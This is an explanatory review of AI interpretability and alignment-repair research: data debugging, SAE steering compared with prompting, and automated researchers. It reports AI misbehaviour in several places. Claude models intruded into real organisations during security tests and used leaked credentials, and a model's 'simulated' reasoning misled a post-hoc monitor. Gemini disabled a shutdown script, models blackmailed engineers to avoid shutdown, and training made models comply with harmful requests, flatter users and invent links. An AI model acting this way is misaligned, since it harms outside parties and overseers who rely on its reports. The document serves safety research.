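Suppose that in one group of pairs, refusal features appear only in the preferred response in 10% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 40%, so the average score is −0.30. If the average for other pairs is +0.05, the signal is −0.35, and training on this group teaches the model to refuse less. The comparison with other pairs is necessary because preferred responses may be longer, and longer text activates more features of every kind.

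To test the predictions, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its responses before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed. A second version of the method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. It has less data to work with, because many of these kinds each make up only about 0.1% of the dataset, or some 260 pairs. Both figures describe changes in SAE features on prompts from Dolci itself, so they do not measure how much a user would notice.

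Safety tests provided more direct evidence. Preference training improved the models' general abilities but also made them comply with more harmful requests, as the method had predicted. The search found pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Many of these prompts used fiction as an excuse. One described an imaginary world without ethics and asked the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a dealer for a certain substance.

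Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes learned behaviors that few developers would think to test for. After training, the model praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions, although its general sycophancy had barely changed. It became more likely to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. It also added many more links when people asked for help with sensitive topics, and almost all of them were invented.

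### Which of the repairs worked?

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted lesson. Two of them, steering during training and inoculation prompting, are close to methods tested against emergent misalignment. Filtering removes the examples, or just the words, that teach the behaviour. Reward shaping changes what training rewards:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

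Suppose a response earns 3 points, one of them for complying with a harmful request. Setting λ = 1 cancels that point, leaving a total of 2. Setting λ = 2 subtracts another point, so the model learns to refuse more than it would from the data alone.

The table shows how the four repairs affected refusals. The researchers tested them on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Repair | Effect on refusals |
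|---|---|
| Filtering | Can block the lesson but cannot teach the opposite |
| Reward shaping | The only one that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones |
| Steering | Weakened the refusal direction when applied to preferred responses, worked better on rejected ones |
| Inoculation prompting | No consistent improvement |

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined OLMo 2 7B, which had also learned to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Removing the training examples that a probe flagged reduced this behaviour by 63% without hurting general performance. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those examples instead reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were the wrong way round.

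The researchers also planted faults in the data to see whether they could remove them. They altered the responses to 5% of the prompts so that the model would mention goblins, and goblins then appeared in about half of its responses to unrelated questions. The repairs greatly reduced these mentions. Filtering out individual words was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness, which affect a whole response.

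The repairs were less precise when behaviours were related. In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce a single type of formatting at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables. Most methods also reduced the other types, because a probe trained to detect bold text, for example, tended to respond to heavy formatting in general. Repairs based on SAE features affected the other types less, but they also reduced the target less.

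Behaviours tied to one kind of prompt were the hardest to repair. The researchers tried to reduce the physics sycophancy, the fan fiction, the invented links and the model's ability to recognise test questions. The best repair lowered all four on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable, and it did not eliminate them. Training still encouraged fan fiction after the researchers filtered out the fan fiction examples. They later found a much larger group of similar examples in an earlier stage of Olmo's training, and preference training may have amplified what the model learned from them.

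*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* suggests that refusal is an unusually easy case. The researchers scored 25,000 examples from that earlier stage of Olmo's training for their likely effect on various behaviours, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model. Refusal was the main behaviour that filtering could change. Many others came back even when the model trained on a narrow slice of the data, such as coding examples alone. If a behaviour comes from learning to act as an assistant in general, it may not be traceable to a small set of examples.

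In the Olmo work, internal evidence was most useful for finding faults. The researchers used it to pick out a few hundred suspicious pairs among 260,000 without having to name the fault first. Once they knew about a fault, they could sometimes repair it, and some repairs, such as deleting fan fiction found by keyword search, did not need the model's activations.

### What did Claude models believe when they attacked real systems?

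Some faults appear only after training, in circumstances the developer did not plan. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

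Some of the models called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic at first concluded that they believed this. In September, after studying the matter more closely and discovering a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion. It conceded that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their written reasoning.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

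The investigators tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet by showing separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly described only 1% as real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

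The investigators then edited the transcript and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. When they added signs of a real system, the model noted that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time, the same as before. It stopped pursuing the planned upload only when they inserted an explicit statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

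Anthropic also examined the activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of text. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. They gave three hints that Mythos 5 was less certain than it claimed:

- Where the model called its environment simulated, the lens detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text.
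- The model referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA text indicated that the environment was real.
- When the investigators questioned the model and it described its actions as harmless, the NLA text repeatedly described rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%).

Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive. An NLA can make things up, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise what the model is writing. It would help to know how often the NLA describes a simulated environment as real. The activations are consistent with the other evidence, but the reruns are stronger evidence because they show what changed the model's actions.

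The other incidents had partly different causes. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 still acted against the target when the investigators added new information.

| Information added | Reruns with action against the target |
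|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A direct instruction that access was forbidden | 0% |

Teaching models to recognise real systems might have helped the research model, but it would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which needed to check whether it had permission.

### What did Anthropic change?

Anthropic searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning but found no single cause. Mild forms appeared in 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined, but did not become more common as training went on. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may partly explain why newer models do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two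 newer models did so only after correctly concluding that the environment was fake.

Anthropic considers this improvement a side effect of other changes in training, not a result of the investigation, because it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely while it trained these models. After the incidents, it added tests of these behaviours to its pre-release checks, including an exercise with no permitted solution. It also built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, made its environments more secure and set requirements for outside partners who test models without the usual safeguards.

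Secure environments would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

The investigation also exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's existing monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when it could not. Anthropic plans to make the monitor harder to mislead. The evidence for this repair came from hiding text from the monitor, not from examining activations.

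### Why have research groups changed direction?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim at reverse-engineering neural networks completely. Nanda and colleagues, who belong to the team, announced in December 2025 that it had given up this goal in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". They gave several reasons:

- Progress towards complete reverse engineering had been disappointing, in their own work and elsewhere.
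- Existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools.
- Newer models showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests.
- Highly capable AI might be only two to five years away, so they especially valued research that would pay off by then.

The team's poor results with SAEs on several practical tasks also influenced the decision. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that simple probes and steering vectors work better when researchers already know which concept they want.

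The team now chooses a practical goal for safety, finds a task on current models that measures progress towards it, and tries the simplest methods first. In its study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it found the cause of a fault and a repair without looking at any activations. The model was solving maths problems and had learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion over two conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

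Nanda and colleagues do not rule out complete reverse engineering. They think current methods capture the main, understandable structure in a model but have made little progress on the many messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. They want reverse engineering to continue as one approach among several, and to be judged by whether it helps with practical tasks.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of models' mechanisms, built up from interpretable components and their interactions. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models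 think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

One of Lindsey's reasons complicates DeepMind's advice to start by reading a model's reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the reasoning explained Gemini's behaviour, but it will be less useful if models do more of their reasoning only in their activations. Lindsey also cites the need to investigate incidents like those involving Mythos 5, where what a model wrote was a poor guide to what it would do.

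### What do critics say?

Some critics think the change of direction gives up too much. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader cites Newton and Darwin to defend curiosity-driven research, on much the same grounds as David Bau. Another replies that most progress comes from modest improvements. A third, who has long been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability, welcomes the change but thinks the old programme's failure was entirely foreseeable.

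Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but they argue that it already attracts more researchers than its value justifies. They disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They suggest exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for a task that can confirm the result. Lindsey's team, which they consider unusually successful, allows more exploration and uses such tasks mainly as a final check.

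*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging pragmatic interpretability work by the same scores as methods that ignore a model's internals, even though interpretability takes extra effort. Under that standard, work survives if it scores well, even if it explains little. The essay gives NLAs as an example of a tool that serves neither purpose, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the text, and the text may be invented.

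The Mythos 5 investigation gives this criticism some support. Anthropic could not tell whether the NLA had detected a hidden motive or merely described the model's argument, and tracing the NLA's text back to particular activations might have helped. But complete reverse engineering could not have answered the question either, because nobody has done it for a model that large.

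## Do fixes based on internal findings beat fixes made without them?

A repair that starts from a model's internals usually takes more work than rewriting the prompt or adding training data, so it has to give a better result to be worthwhile. Stephen Casper, who later led one of the studies of latent adversarial training, argued this in a series of essays in 2023. In Casper's view, interpretability tools compete with every other way of testing and debugging a model, and researchers should not judge them more leniently because they are difficult or interesting. Casper also complained that the field relied on hand-picked examples and toy problems, and that engineers working on real alignment problems rarely used its tools. Orgad and colleagues' checklist includes much the same test, which is whether a result beats standard methods.

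### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives both methods the same data and the same amount of tuning. Suppose a steering vector does nothing, but random error shifts each measured score by about 3 points. A researcher who tries 14 strengths and reports the best will find a gain of about 5 points on average, while a researcher who writes a single prompt will find none. Choosing the strength on one set of inputs and measuring the result on another removes this advantage.

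Researchers should also compare the fix with strong alternatives, including a carefully written prompt and a fine-tuned model, because beating the unrepaired model shows only that a method has some effect. Like any repair, each method must also pass tests on new kinds of input and checks for side effects.

### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large test along these lines for two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model must work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. For each layer they tested, the researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and produced 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that worked best on five instructions and scored it on five others. For the prompting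 baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the score is zero, so a method gets no credit for mentioning the bridge in incoherent text.

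The steering scores in the table are averages over two layers of each model. Detection is the separate task of recognising text that contains the concept. It is scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (learned edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.68 | | |
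| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 | |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | | | 0.914 |

On average, prompting and fine-tuning beat every method that steers along a single direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closest. Prompting barely beat fine-tuning on the smaller model but beat it by a wide margin on the bigger one, probably because the bigger model follows instructions better. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning. It changes activations, but it learns the change from examples and doesn't require any finding about how the model works.

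Being good at detection did not make a method good at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier evidence that a probe can detect information the model does not use. Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

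The test favours prompting in one respect, because developers train chat models to follow instructions and "include this concept" is an easy one. Prompting lacks this advantage when a fault persists despite instructions. In the hiring study, for example, telling models to ignore race failed, but editing their activations worked. The SAEs also did worse because of their poor automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words rather than broader ideas.

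In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested how much it would help to have better labels. They matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B with the tags users give posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

The comparison with LoRA is loose because LoRA was scored on the original concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so LoRA might have too. Keeping only the best-matched features doesn't help a developer who needs to change one particular behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

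### SAEs against simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the practical problem of detecting requests with harmful intent. They expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to work better than an ordinary probe on new kinds of request, because the classifier would have less room to fit spurious cues.

They trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations for about 4,000 requests. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous request. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that had not appeared in training.

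The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar requests, but it did distinctly worse on the new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between single features and the linear probe.

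The SAEs had lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations had an AUROC about 0.05 lower on new data than one trained on the original activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

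The winning probe also reads activations, so these results are not a reason to ignore a model's internals. The SAEs also helped the probe. Smith and colleagues learned from them that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and removed this cue before comparing the classifiers.

Even that use may not require an SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could expose spurious cues and poor data about as well as SAEs could. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but lost their advantage once the researchers had searched hard for a strong baseline.

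### A case where SAE features won

*Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem at a company that used a language model to write software tests. The company wanted tests without regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text. It had reportedly tried better prompts and having a second model rewrite the code, but had given up on both.

The researchers trained SAEs on three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a billion tokens of Python code and related instructions. Training took only about nine GPU-hours. They then used the features that respond to regular expressions to detect these expressions and steer the model away from them. In their comparison, which included directions found with probes, no other method suppressed regular expressions better without doing more harm elsewhere.

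This is useful evidence because the problem was real and the obvious fixes had already failed. But Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the advantage appeared where labelled data were scarce, and that each success like this is a single example. Smith and colleagues add that a regular expression is a simple concept, which an SAE is likely to capture well.

One critic proposed an even simpler alternative, in which a program would check the output every 100 tokens or so. If it found a regular expression, it would go back, insert a comment telling the model not to use one, and let the model continue. Steering might still take less compute, since the model would not have to write the same passage twice. But the company had other priorities and did not put Sieve into production.

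### Changing what the training data teach

Position bias shrank mainly through larger models and reasoning, without a targeted fix. Better training data has reduced other faults. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses one of them. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Teaching Claude why*.

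Training on cases much like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training generalised better when it used conversations in which the user, rather than the model, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the model only gave advice. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that 3 million tokens of such advice helped as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. In a further comparison, training on examples of good behaviour cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on the same examples with the ethical reasoning written out cut it to 3%.

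Kutasov and colleagues' results show how much a developer can achieve without an internal method, and why a fine-tuned baseline needs well-chosen examples. An internal method that beats training on cases that resemble the test may still do worse than training on good advice. However, the study compared kinds of training data, so it does not show that an internal method would have done worse.

### Automated researchers

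In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a project from Anthropic's Fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for fixes. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults, one at a time, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks.

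Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged general abilities.

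In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. Using several benchmarks was important. When one team optimised for a single test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model processes), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

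For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers wrote 30 proposals for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers saw no results and could not revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also chosen from about 150 attempts, enough for luck alone to raise the top score. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest.

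The fixes also lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The program accepted these methods because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. In a week-long search for a single method to correct ten faults together in a 32-billion-parameter model, the best submission scored 48 but refused too many harmless requests. The best one that passed every check scored 22.

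### Did the winning methods use internals?

At least one fix based on internal findings beat fixes made without them. The agents could work on activations, and 24% of their 1,601 proposals involved steering. The winning method for sycophancy steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the model to match the copy's output probabilities, so the finished model needs no steering. Chen and colleagues repeated this search with fewer options to see what each option added.

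| What the agents could use | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching the output probabilities of a copy | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

Steering and the other methods allowed only in the last search together added about 8 of the 26 points. Most of the gain came from a better training objective. Each search ran only once, so the exact shares are uncertain.

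Findings about internals also influenced methods that look like ordinary training. The agents' best method for deception changed only the attention weights, to avoid disturbing factual recall, which earlier research had located in the neuron blocks. The best human proposal for the same fault cited an experiment on Gemma-2-2B in which copying in activations from a neutral prompt raised the model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. This suggested that the model still had the right answer. Neither proposal included a test of whether the internal finding improved the method.

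Chen and colleagues' second experiment is a clearer case of a fix made without looking at the model's internals. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and could change only the training data. In about 60 hours, it got the early version to an alignment score of 65% with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% may overstate how well its method works, because the early version had already received some alignment training and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score.

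### Faults that no benchmark measures

All of these fixes depended on a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise if a fault is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it. Defenders of interpretability think internal evidence matters most in such cases. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that two models can give the same answers for different reasons. One may compute them soundly while the other uses a shortcut that will fail on other inputs, and a benchmark without those inputs cannot distinguish the two models.

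Lee and colleagues attach conditions to this argument. A claim about a model's internals must be specific enough for an experiment to disprove it, and must hold when other researchers repeat the work or change the data. Ideally, it should also predict failures. They concede that many current findings fall short, because changing a feature often affects several behaviours, or works on one input and fails on a similar one.

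Casper's essays support part of this defence. Casper considered work on internal mechanisms essential for addressing faults that appear only in response to a rare trigger, but denied that mechanistic interpretability was the only way to fix them. Casper recommended alternatives such as latent adversarial training, which does not require finding the trigger first.

The evidence supports defenders of interpretability best when the task is to find a fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests until researchers used steering to weaken its ability to recognise that it was being tested. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, and researchers should check that result in the same way. More behavioural audits cannot fully replace this check, because a model may recognise those as tests too.

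However, behavioral tests are sometimes more useful than internal evidence. In the Mythos 5 investigation, rerunning the model on edited transcripts was more informative than reading its activations, and required no access to its internals.

The audit of 58 fine-tuned models allows a more direct comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the hidden behaviour nearly twice as often with steering and neuron readings as with outputs alone. But behaviours added by fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than faults that arise in ordinary training. The auditor also only had to name each behaviour, so the audit doesn't show whether the extra evidence would have led to better repairs.
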